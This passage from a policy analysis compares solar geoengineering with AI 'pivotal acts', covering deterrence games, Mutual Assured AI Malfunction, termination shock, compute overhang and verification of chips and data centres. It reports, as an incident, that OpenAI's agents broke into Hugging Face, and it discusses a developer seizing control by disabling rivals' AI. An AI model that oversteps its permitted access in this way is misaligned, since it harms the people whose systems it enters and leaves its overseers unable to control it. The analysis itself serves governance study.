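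The groups lost 44% of their possible earnings to these swings, twice the 22% they lost through escalation. Abatayo and colleagues think the teams avoided extreme moves to prevent a fight, which made the total harder to predict. Even the teams that wanted the least production, which could now resist it, earned an average of 33 points a round instead of 70. The teams that wanted the most dropped from 115 to 23.

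The swings became smaller as the teams gained experience but did not disappear. With only two teams they cost just 8%, so a contest between two superpowers might be steadier than one among many states. But each version had only six groups of six teams. The teams could not talk to one another, each round started afresh, and production had no side effects. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that communication would probably improve the results.

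A more basic limit is that all the teams chose at the same time, so no team could make a threat, wait to see whether others backed down and then respond, as state B does in Parker and colleagues' game. The experiment is good evidence that using countermeasures can be very wasteful, at least among strangers who cannot talk, but it provides little evidence about whether the threat of countermeasures would prevent a deployment.

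### When nobody can respond afterwards

A second illustration changes the game to fit a pivotal act. A still gets 5 if it succeeds and B still loses 6 if it accepts the result. But A now controls the most powerful AI and has disabled everyone else's, so B would lose 8 by resisting. B would therefore accept, which means it no longer has a veto. A can foresee this and goes ahead.

B then has to act earlier. Suppose it can strike while A is still preparing, and that a strike makes B lose 3 and A lose 4. Losing 3 is better than losing 6, so B strikes. If A knows that B can see its preparations, it expects to lose 4 by starting them, so it doesn't. B has its veto back, but the veto now depends on B seeing the preparations in time.

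If B can't see what A does, it can't make a strike depend on A's behavior, so A gains nothing by behaving well. A loses 4 if B strikes, whether or not A prepares, and gains 5 by preparing if B doesn't strike. A therefore prepares. B can work this out, so it strikes, and A loses 4 and B loses 3. Both would have got 0 if A had not prepared and B had been able to check.

With imperfect information, false alarms matter as well as missed preparations. Suppose B notices 70% of real preparations, wrongly raises the alarm 10% of the time when there are none, and strikes at every alarm. A expects to lose 1.3 by preparing (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5) and 0.4 by holding back, so it holds back. If the false alarm rate rises to 40%, A expects to lose 1.6 by holding back, so it prepares. B can therefore make A more likely to prepare by raising more false alarms, even if B is no worse at spotting real preparations.

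The game also assumes that B loses little by striking. If A could retaliate with nuclear weapons, a strike might lower B's payoff by far more than 6, and B would have to accept whatever A did. A government that suspects a company on its own territory would lose much less by acting, since it can shut the company down.

All of these numbers are invented, just to show which facts matter. They apply only to a pivotal act, because other countries can still respond after an ordinary release, as they can after solar geoengineering.

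### Whether a stated plan speeds up the race

In a "security dilemma", the steps one state takes to protect itself alarm others, whose responses make everyone less safe. *Avoiding Atmospheric Anarchy* identifies several features of geoengineering that could cause such a dilemma, including its low cost, the possibility of acting alone and uncertainty about a deployment's purpose. The Planetary Security Initiative (2026) reports a related argument that treating solar geoengineering as a field of strategic competition could make international cooperation harder.

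Andrew Critch made a similar argument about pivotal acts in 2022. He accepted that powerful AI could cause human extinction and that somebody would have to restrain careless developers, but he denied that the first developer to build a safe system should shut the others down by force. He argued that before the developer could do this, it would probably have built AI with other surprising abilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and they could help bring in regulation.

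Critch also argued that intending a pivotal act does harm even if nobody ever carries it out. Rivals may learn of the plan from employees who leave, and may fear even for their physical safety. He also cites rivals' fear as an argument for pivotal processes. The developer's own staff may come to distrust each other. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Critch thought humanity should have a way to shut down dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI developers building it.

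One critic of his argument pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The danger is easy to understand and there are many ideas for regulating the research, yet the world has not banned it. The critic saw no reason to expect a better result for AI, where the danger is harder to see and far more money is at stake. Someone replied that gain-of-function research threatens individuals more than governments, and that officials might respond differently to an AI that could overthrow them. This is plausible, but it also means a demonstration might have to be very alarming to work.

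The critic who raised gain-of-function research also said that Critch had listed the drawbacks of aiming for a lone act without comparing them with the difficulty of the alternative. The critic thought a lone act was many times more likely to happen than an effective agreement among all the major governments, even after allowing for rivals' reactions. This would be a strong reply if a lone act were feasible, but other participants doubted that destroying the chips would achieve much, since governments would rebuild the factories and treat the developer as an enemy. To prevent this, the developer would need nearly the power of a world government. A plan that needs so much power would alarm rivals more and take longer to carry out, so the objections about feasibility and rivals' reactions reinforce each other.

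A third reply was that well-meaning teams need not race if each would be equally happy for another to succeed. But they would have to trust each other's motives and technical judgment. By the logic of the unilateralist's curse, the team that trusts its own system too much is the most likely to act.

The EA Forum post *Claim* gives Critch some support from game theory, though its author had not carefully checked the results. In its model, two equally capable developers each decide whether to speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at powerful AI has a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which both developers lose 1 point. If the attempt succeeds, the developer that gets there first gains 0.4 and the other gains 0.2.

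If the first success lets its developer control all further AI development, the world takes only one gamble, however many developers race. A developer that expects its rival to race then loses 0.09 on average by racing and 0.16 by holding back, so it races, even though neither would lose anything if both held back. If the first success doesn't give that control, two racing developers take two gambles. A developer whose rival races then loses 0.36 by racing and still loses 0.16 by holding back, and holding back is better whatever the rival does. The prospect of a pivotal act removes this reason to hold back, so two developers who would both prefer to wait can end up racing because each fears the other will.

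The same numbers can also be used to argue for pivotal acts. If both developers are going to race anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 30% with a pivotal act and 51% without one. So Critch's argument is strongest when developers are still undecided about racing, and much weaker when commercial competition already has them racing at full speed. Nobody has measured how much a rival's plan for a pivotal act would speed developers up.

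### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an adaptation of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state has no reason to bid for AI dominance if it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would not wait for the leading state to build superintelligence, because that state could then either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. It adds that large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect, since burying a data centre would add years and great expense and would not keep out spies. On this view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, and no government has to negotiate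 it. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because states would break it unless threatened with force, and an American crash project because China would not let the United States build superintelligence unopposed.

Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state must respond. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it can wait to see whether one happens. Under MAIM, a state has to respond before the project succeeds, as in the second game, so MAIM depends much more on what each state knows about the others' plans.

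Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs maintenance. They want states to make the order of escalation clear, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, so that nobody mistakes a limited move for the start of a war. They also want states to keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The model for this agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. States should also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help them tell whether a data centre is running ordinary services or is part of a bid for dominance. States could even agree on joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give states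 a reason to accept verification.

The proposal need not conflict with Critch's argument, although in both cases one actor threatens to disable another's AI. A state can avoid sabotage under MAIM by not making a bid for dominance, so it has a reason to slow down, whereas a developer planning a pivotal act gives rivals a reason to hurry because it intends to stop everyone, whatever they do. But outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart, since a state that could reliably disable every rival's AI projects for the sake of deterrence would already have much of what it needed for a pivotal act.

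MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but considers the arrangement stable only if each side can see enough of the other's activity and has enough capacity to sabotage it. The second game shows why both are needed, since a state that can't see its rival's activity will either miss real preparations or strike at imaginary ones, and a state that can't strike has no threat to make.

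*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that deterrence has an advantage over racing because it slows down both sides. But the paper warns that covert sabotage may become impossible as surveillance improves and projects become more resistant to attack. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Parker and colleagues worry about the same gap in geoengineering, since a state without intermediate options has to choose between giving in and starting a war.

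The chance that some state attacks a harmless project also grows with the number of states that could strike. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project is an unacceptable risk, which gives the decision to the most nervous rival. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the lone actor now trying to prevent a catastrophe. Joint decisions about sabotage would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but they would take longer and make a planned strike harder to keep secret.

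### What would settle the question

There is some historical evidence that frightened states resort to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases don't show that the threat of sabotage deters anyone, because the targets went ahead with their programmes until somebody attacked them, and North Korea built its weapons anyway. None involved two rivals that could each sabotage the other. A better precedent would be two states that both held back because each knew the other could wreck its project, and that continued to do so when one gained an advantage.

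Researchers could test part of the theory by repeating the Bologna experiment with a team that moves first, another that can announce a threat, and a set chance that the second team sees what the first is doing. In the AI version, the second team would have to strike before the first one finished. If teams held back when detection was good and rushed when it was poor, this would support both MIRI's condition and the games above. If they rushed even when detection was good, the threat itself would be the likely cause. Students playing for about 20 euros are a poor substitute for governments, but a theory that failed under these simple conditions would be hard to trust in a crisis.

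The behaviour of real governments would be stronger evidence. If the United States and China came to believe that each could sabotage the other's AI projects, they might invite inspectors in and use the incident channel they announced in September 2026 to clear up false alarms, which would suggest that threats of sabotage are stabilising. They might instead hide their largest projects, move them underground and shorten their schedules, which would suggest that such threats provoke rivals. Rivals' schedules would also be the best test of Critch's claim. If it is right, a credible report that one developer was planning a pivotal act should make the others speed up by more than the general pace of the industry explains.

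If one government starts a serious solar geoengineering programme, the response of other governments will be the main evidence to watch. If opponents demanded and got a share in the decision, they would be behaving as Parker and colleagues hope. If they instead began secret work on warming agents, the climate clash would be the better guide.

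## Whether the act could be undone

Opponents of a solar geoengineering programme would have months or years to respond, but the programme could still be hard to undo. People call acts irreversible for different reasons. An act may have lasting effects, as when a species dies out. It may create dependence, as when a town grows up behind a sea wall that can no longer be safely removed. Or it may spread knowledge or set a precedent that nobody can withdraw, as when somebody publishes the recipe for a poison. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would probably have few lasting effects, but a large programme could create severe dependence.

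### What would remain after the flights stopped

The particles would fall out of the stratosphere within one to two years, according to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026). The planet would then move back towards the climate it would have had without the programme.

Ocean currents may not return to their earlier state as neatly. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, used 150-year simulations in one climate model to study the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and tends to weaken with warming. In two programmes with the same temperature targets, injecting mostly at 15° south slowed the weakening, while injecting mostly at 30° north and south stopped it. Tjiputra, Olivié and colleagues (2026), in *Legacy of stratospheric aerosol injection for limiting global warming*, report that such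 changes could outlast the programme. In their simulations, temperatures in the far north over the centuries after the flights stopped depended heavily on how the programme had changed the circulation, which also affected sea ice and permafrost.

These are idealised results from single models. Some of the lasting effects might be welcome, since a stronger circulation could be better than a collapsing one, but the effects depend on where the deployer chooses to release the material.

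A deployment would spread little new knowledge, because scientists already know from volcanic eruptions that the method cools the planet. The precedent might matter more, because if one state cooled the planet alone and suffered no penalty, others would conclude that they could do the same.

### How termination shock would happen

If a fleet that had held back 1°C of warming for several decades stopped flying, the world would warm very little at first and then very fast for several years. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) calculates that 98% of the particles would remain after a week and 92% after a month, and that the layer would take more than eight months to shrink by half. The oceans would delay the warming further. After a sudden change in the energy reaching the Earth, about a quarter of the eventual temperature change arrives within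 a year and half within a decade.

The best-known estimate of how fast the planet would warm if solar geoengineering stopped suddenly comes from *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013), which compares simulations from eleven climate models. In these simulations, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year while a dimmer sun offset the warming. After 50 years the simulated planet was on average 0.12°C warmer than before industrialisation, compared with 1.33°C without the dimming. The modellers then restored the sun to full strength. Over the next decade the planet warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as it did under rising carbon dioxide alone, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7.0 times.

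The Arctic warmed by about 2.4°C per decade after the dimming stopped, compared with 0.7°C without any geoengineering. The averages imply a global rate of roughly 1.1°C per decade (1.33°C in 50 years is about 0.27°C per decade, multiplied by 4.1). For comparison, Parker and Irvine put the peak rate in a very high emissions scenario at about 0.5°C per decade.

Jones and colleagues stress that these simulations are not forecasts. Restoring the sun at once is also modestly harsher than letting particles settle. In the one model for which they compared the two methods, the temperature gap shrank to about a third in 6.4 years after the dimming stopped and in 8.3 years after aerosol injection stopped. Much of the change in rainfall differed between models, though many showed the Mediterranean, the Caribbean and northern South America becoming drier as they warmed.

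The temperature would end up roughly where it would have been anyway, so the added harm comes from the speed of the warming. SRM360 cites a study in which species would have to move almost three times as fast to stay in a suitable climate as they would under moderate warming.

### Whether anyone would let it happen

Parker and Irvine think governments could avoid termination shock fairly easily. The shock would happen only if geoengineering had been producing substantial cooling, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months or longer, and governments could prevent any one of these.

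Suppose that 0.2°C per decade, the fastest warming in an optimistic emissions scenario, is a tolerable rate. About half of the warming from a sudden stop would arrive within a decade, so a programme that provided up to about 0.4°C of cooling could stop suddenly without exceeding that rate. The ordinary warming from greenhouse gases would add to this. A larger programme could end gradually, taking 50 years for each degree of cooling.

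If an accident interrupted the flights, governments would have months to restart them. One study that SRM360 cites found that a large programme interrupted for a year would lose 20% of its cooling, then recover it quickly. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stardust and a law professor, adds that instruments could detect a thinning layer about a year before surface temperatures responded, which would leave time to bring in reserves. Stardust has a commercial interest in SAI, but this estimate agrees with Parker and Irvine's.

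Parker and Irvine also consider what could force a programme to end. An attacker would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and any capable country with spare aircraft could replace them. A lack of money would rarely force a stop. Assuming a first-year cost of $50 billion, they found that world output would have to fall by more than 90% before this exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the twenty largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. They also do not expect opponents of geoengineering to demand a sudden stop, just as opponents of a nuclear power station would not want it to melt down.

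Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, accept much of this but object that it relies on governments behaving sensibly during a disaster. They call termination shock a "latent risk", a danger that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. A severe solar storm could damage aircraft, satellites and power grids for months. A pandemic could leave too few people or too little political attention to keep the flights going. After a nuclear war, smoke would chill a planet that SAI was already cooling, and the planet could heat up rapidly once the smoke and SAI particles had gone.

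Estimates of the chance of a large solar storm over about a decade range from 0.46% to 20.3%, and one estimate of the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year. If the second figure held for the 50 years it would take to phase out 1°C of cooling safely, the chance of such a war in that time would be about 36%. The 0.9% figure comes from a single model, and most of the harm would come from the war itself. But the calculation shows that a slow phase-out, which protects against the effects of a sudden stop, also gives more time for a disaster to cause one.

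Tang and Kemp do not think that countries would be certain to restart the cooling just because they could afford to. They point out that governments did not buy three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine, which would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion. The example is weaker than it looks, because a rich country that had vaccinated its own people gained much less from vaccinating others, whereas a country that restarted the cooling would protect itself, and one willing country would be enough to restart it.

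It would have to be a country with suitable aircraft, however. Parker and Irvine's case depends on several states having separate fleets or spare aircraft, and they concede that fewer states would have them if SAI proved harder or more expensive than expected. Horton, Smith and Keith count only ten states that could build the aircraft. A programme run by a single state might have no backup at all, particularly if other states had refused to take part. If many states built fleets, the planet would be safer from termination shock, but more states could become the free driver.

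The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the programme. Tang and Kemp agree that limited cooling carries little danger and recommend it as the main safeguard. They doubt that governments would stop there, because governments are most likely to resort to SAI when warming is severe, and would then want a lot of cooling. Parker and Irvine seem right about accidents and regional disasters. Tang and Kemp have the better argument about a heavy programme during a global catastrophe, and they conclude that the worst outcomes with SAI are worse than the worst outcomes of climate change alone.

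### Dependence through delay

Governments could also lengthen their dependence on cooling by cutting emissions more slowly. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, starts from a comparison supporters often make between geoengineering and painkillers, which relieve symptoms while the patient deals with the cause. She argues that the usual case for cooling also supports slowing the energy transition, though its supporters don't intend this. If governments should adopt policies that reduce costs, and cooling reduces the harm from emissions, then a slower and cheaper transition combined with cooling looks better than a fast one.

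In economic models of climate policy, too, the best level of total emissions is higher when solar geoengineering is allowed. In one model that Clark cites, it rises by roughly 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 15 years' worth at today's rate. Almost everyone in the field says that cooling must not replace emissions cuts, but Clark finds that they mean different things by this. Some mean only that emissions should not exceed the models' best level once cooling is available. She thinks most people would take it to mean that cooling is no reason to emit more than we should without it.

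The extra emissions would leave later generations with a larger clean-up, and they would have to keep cooling the planet until they finished it. Clark calls this "intergenerational addiction", and those generations could not have consented to it either. She cites an estimate that machines removing 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year would use 300 exajoules of energy a year, more than half of what the world uses today. At that rate, the extra 600 billion tonnes would take 20 years to remove.

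Clark objects to using SAI as a reason to delay emissions cuts, but leaves open whether governments should research or use it at all. A government could meet her objection by using SAI without slowing its own emissions cuts. But a government acting alone controls only its own emissions. Other countries could respond to the cooling by burning more coal, and the government would then have to cool more, or for longer, to keep the same temperature. A joint programme could at least make emissions cuts a condition of the cooling.

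Parker and Irvine add that once several countries can keep a programme going, no single opponent can end it. This protects the world from a reckless stop, but people the programme harms may also be unable to end it, especially if they are poor.

### What an AI developer could take back

None of these papers applies the argument to releasing AI systems or to pivotal acts, so the comparison from here on is an inference.

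An AI developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes because it runs on computers the developer controls, although rivals may already have trained their own systems on its answers. The developer can't withdraw an open model once others have copied the weights, the numbers that training produces. Unlike particles in the stratosphere, the files do not disappear by themselves. A weak model will matter less as better ones appear, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous until other people build defences.

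A published training method is even harder to withdraw than released weights, because people remember it and can explain it to others. It is also harder to use, because training a new model takes more hardware than running an existing one. Limits on chips can therefore slow the use of a published method more than the use of released weights.

Even a hosted model can create dependence. Suppose the customers of the firm selling office-work AI in the earlier example have dismissed most of their clerks. If the firm switched the system off, payrolls and insurance claims would stop the same day. SRM360 says that if SAI stopped, there would be months to restart it, whereas a power grid failure has almost immediate effects. An AI service that a whole economy relies on would be more like the grid, though customers could keep a second supplier.

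A pivotal act needs a lasting effect, but its physical effects might be temporary. If a developer destroyed the world's advanced chips, manufacturers could replace them within years, so the developer would have to keep enforcing a ban. It could stop safely only if something had removed the danger for good, such as a reliable way to align powerful AI or defences strong enough to make a reckless project harmless.

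The actor might also discover that it had been wrong about the danger. It could then lift the ban, provided its own AI still followed instructions, but it could not make up for the years people had gone without the technology or repair the relations it had destroyed. By contrast, a government that regretted 0.2°C of cooling could stop its flights and reverse nearly all of the effects within a few years.

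### Overhang

The closest parallel to termination shock is an overhang, a stock of chips and methods that builds up while something holds AI development back. Greenhouse gases can accumulate while a layer of particles masks their warming, and chips can accumulate while a ban prevents large training runs. Suddenly losing the particle layer or lifting the ban could release several years of change at once.

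Suppose that, without a halt, the computing power a developer could use for its largest training run would grow fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. If a two-year halt freezes the size of training runs while chipmakers carry on as before, the largest run could grow 25-fold as soon as the halt ends.

This assumes that companies keep buying chips at the old pace, that everyone obeys the halt, and that a developer could immediately use as many chips in one run as it would have without the halt. It also leaves out improvements in methods. If researchers kept cutting the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, two years of progress would multiply the jump by nine. The figures below are illustrative.

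| During a two-year halt | Possible jump when it ends |
|---|---|
| Usable computing power grows fivefold a year and methods also improve threefold a year | 225-fold |
| Usable computing power grows fivefold a year and methods stand still | 25-fold |
| Usable computing power grows twofold a year and methods stand still | 4-fold |
| Neither grows | None |

The jump would probably be less than 25-fold. Companies buy many of their chips because they expect to train better models and sell them, so investors would probably pay for fewer during a halt. But some demand would continue because chips also run existing models for customers, and developers who expected the halt to end soon might stockpile them. Developers also learn from each larger run how to manage the next one, so a team that had never trained anything between 1 and 25 units would probably fail several times before it succeeded.

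If computing power grows fivefold a year, a 25-fold increase represents two years of ordinary progress, not a 25-fold gain in capability. An overhang therefore brings developers to roughly where they would have been, just as temperatures in the climate models rose towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering.

The speed of the catch-up matters more. If developers needed a year after a two-year halt to return to the old path, they would fit three years of growth into one, moving at three times the usual pace. If they needed two years, they would move at twice the usual pace. If they never caught up, the halt would have caused a permanent delay and no shock. Even a fast catch-up might be worthwhile if people had used the halt to learn how to make AI safe, but it would not be if they had learned little and then had less time to notice problems at each step.

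The parallel fails in two ways. First, a country that resumes injections after a year's break can recover the lost cooling, but resuming a ban on dangerous AI would not help if somebody had built a lethal system during the break. Second, one capable state can keep the planet cool after all the others give up, but a halt on AI, including a ban that follows a pivotal act, fails if one capable developer leaves it. The problem is worse after a pivotal act, because the actor would have disabled everyone who might have taken over the enforcement.

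### Ways out

SAI can be phased out gradually if somebody keeps flying the aerosol missions for long enough. The AI equivalent would be a limit on the size of training runs that rises in steps. Suppose the limit started at a twenty-fifth of the available computing power, which was itself growing fivefold a year. If the limit also rose fivefold a year, it would never catch up. If it rose tenfold a year, the gap would halve each year and close in a little under five years, and development would move about 1.4 times as fast as usual during that time. A regulator would have to enforce the limit throughout, when the temptation to break it would be strongest.

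Backup capacity is also easier to arrange for SAI than for an AI halt. Several states could keep spare aircraft, and each would have a selfish reason to use them. Backup for an AI halt would require several governments that can each inspect data centres and penalise violators, so that the rules survive if one withdraws. A treaty could provide this, but a company that imposed a ban on everyone else could do so only by sharing the power that made the ban possible.

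A limit on chip production would shrink the overhang, just as emissions cuts and carbon removal would reduce the warming that SAI must mask. It could work faster than they would, because chips wear out or become obsolete within years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But knowledge of better methods would remain, which is a reason for MIRI's draft treaty to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Production limits would also hurt hospitals, scientists and ordinary businesses, which use the same chips.

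Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next flagship model may soon provide some evidence about overhang. If computing power grows fivefold a year, six weeks adds only about 20%, so one model will provide little evidence. If the company's later models appeared on the schedule that earlier trends predicted, that would suggest developers can catch up quickly after a pause. A longer halt by several companies would be a better test, especially if outsiders could see whether chip orders fell.

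For SAI, the useful measures are how far the cooling exceeds 0.4°C, how many states could take over the flights, and whether carbon removal is growing fast enough to provide an end date. On the figures above, phasing out 1°C of cooling would take 50 years, while unwinding a 25-fold overhang might take five, so a large SAI programme could take longer to end than an AI ban. But its operators could plan the phase-out using known physics. A pivotal actor would have no end date until somebody solved alignment or built adequate defences, and it would have to avoid even one serious lapse until then. Proof of a safety method that independent experts accepted would do most to reverse that judgment, because the actor could then start lifting its ban at once.

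## What others could check

A state that promises to phase out its solar geoengineering, or a developer that promises to lift its ban on AI, needs other governments to believe it. Those governments would want to know whether anyone is preparing to act or has already acted, whether the act caused a particular harm, and whether the actor's stated reasons are true. Neither the geoengineering literature nor the AI literature compares the two technologies on these questions, so the comparisons here are inferences.

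### Signs of preparation

A state could not easily hide preparations for cooling the whole planet. Yahav and colleagues estimate that delivering 5 million tonnes of solid particles a year would take about 500 aircraft, or about 27 tonnes a day each. Offsetting most of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases added since 1850 would take about 2,000 aircraft. The manufacturer would need years of test flights, and the fleet would then fly every day from airfields that satellites can photograph. Rival governments would probably have several years' warning, although they might not know what the first few aircraft were for.

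Smaller releases are much harder to see. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, describes small outdoor experiments as using between a kilogram and a tonne of material, and intermediate ones as using up to 1,000 tonnes. A single aircraft of the kind Yahav and colleagues assume could deliver 1,000 tonnes in about five weeks. The briefing also lists a lack of transparency by governments and private groups as a difficulty in governing this research.

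A large data centre is the nearest thing AI has to a fleet. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates what an outside observer could see of data centres of different sizes. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
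| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about it |

The 10,000 figure comes mainly from one program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of the few smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of the sites in the sample weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records help only a little, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night.

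Sales records cover more of the hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000. New chips are easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and three firms make the fast memory they need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what.

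Even a complete map of AI chips would not show what they are used for, because the same data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model. AI research is even harder to detect because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), chips and data centres are its only notable physical footprint, and researchers need relatively few chips.

Better training methods weaken the hardware signal further. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today, and training time stays the same. At the slow rate, the model would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, so the site would become too small for satellites to find reliably after a little over two years. At the fast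 rate, this would take about seven months.

The leading developer may still need an enormous site, because it can use efficiency gains to build a better model. A large data centre therefore remains a fair sign of who is ahead, but the lack of one is a much weaker sign that a country can't build what the leader built two years ago. This matters for a pivotal act because the actor would probably be a leader that others can see, while the reckless followers it claims to fear would be harder to find.

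### What inspectors could confirm

Governments could settle more of this if they let inspectors in, as the draft AI treaties require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start these three with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how well those employees lie.

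The other half rely on equipment, namely security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all of these until engineers make substantial progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection visits to data centres as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest level of audit would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception, but its proponents say it isn't feasible yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust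 AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) proposes equipment that rival states could add quickly to existing data centres.

These estimates mostly concern sites that a government has declared. A rival would worry most about data centres on military bases, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that these are much harder to inspect because visitors might learn other secrets.

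### Whether somebody has acted

Once particles are in the stratosphere, any country with the right instruments can measure them. Yahav and colleagues describe satellites that look at the sun through the edge of the atmosphere, measure the particle layer to within about 5%, and cost $150–300 million per system. These satellites can detect changes of roughly a tenth of the natural haze. Scientists can then use the layer's mass, height and particle sizes to calculate how much sunlight it reflects. Measuring the reflected sunlight directly is much cruder, and on Yahav and colleagues' figures it would reveal a programme only once about 5 million tonnes were in the air. That is 5,000 times the amount released in the largest intermediate experiment in POST's briefing.

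Finding out who released the particles is harder, because winds mix material from different sources within weeks. Yahav and colleagues (May 2026) therefore propose two "building blocks" for states that want to cool the planet together. The first is an agreed limit on the layer's cooling effect, which each state could check for itself. The second is a tag in every batch of particles, made of harmless trace elements or isotopes that the manufacturer would add in a particular combination. About 20 markers at ten levels each would give enough combinations to identify every batch. A second signature, known only to the coordinating authority and its laboratories, would expose anyone who copied the public tag. All the measurements would go into a public database.

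They compare this with the network that monitors for nuclear tests, which has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean explosions. They concede that the treaty behind the network has never entered into force. Their plan would start with tiny trials and expand only after each stage had worked, and they consider deployment premature.

Three of the four authors work at Stardust Labs, part of the company developing engineered particles. The fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, advises Stardust on international law and ethics. The tags work only on manufactured solid particles, so a treaty requiring them would rule out the sulphur dioxide that most designs use and favour companies like Stardust. These ties don't make the physics wrong, but nobody has yet shown that tagged particles survive in the stratosphere well enough to identify their source, and independent laboratories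 should test this. The group repeated its case in December in Kushnir (2026), *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*.

A lone deployer would have no reason to tag the material it released. This would hardly matter for a large programme, since everyone could see the aircraft. A small secret release would show up as untagged material, but Yahav and colleagues admit that this would only narrow the list of suspects.

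Companies announce ordinary AI releases because they want customers, but they can also use a powerful model internally for months without announcing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

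Everyone would notice a pivotal act that disabled the world's AI chips, but the victims of a cyberattack might not know whom to blame. A government also couldn't prove to other states that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett points out that the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Blaming a drought on the cooling

Suppose a severe drought used to hit a region one year in twenty, and a cooling programme doubles the risk to one year in ten. Over twenty years, the region should expect two droughts instead of one. But under the old odds it would have had a 26% chance of two or more, so two droughts in twenty years would be weak evidence that the programme had raised the risk.

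Scientists would run a climate model many times with the cooling programme and many times without it, and count the droughts in each set. If the model were right, they would find that the programme had doubled the risk of drought. They could then say that half of such droughts would not have happened without the programme, but not whether this drought was one of them.

The answer also depends on the model, and *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with the head of a non-profit that studies the method, reports that researchers disagree by a factor of two about some basic aerosol physics. The region and the deployer might also disagree about what to compare. The deployer could use the modelled world without cooling, which is hotter and has droughts of its own, and claim that the region was better off overall. The region would probably prefer a comparison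 with its climate thirty years earlier, and no measurement can decide which comparison is fair.

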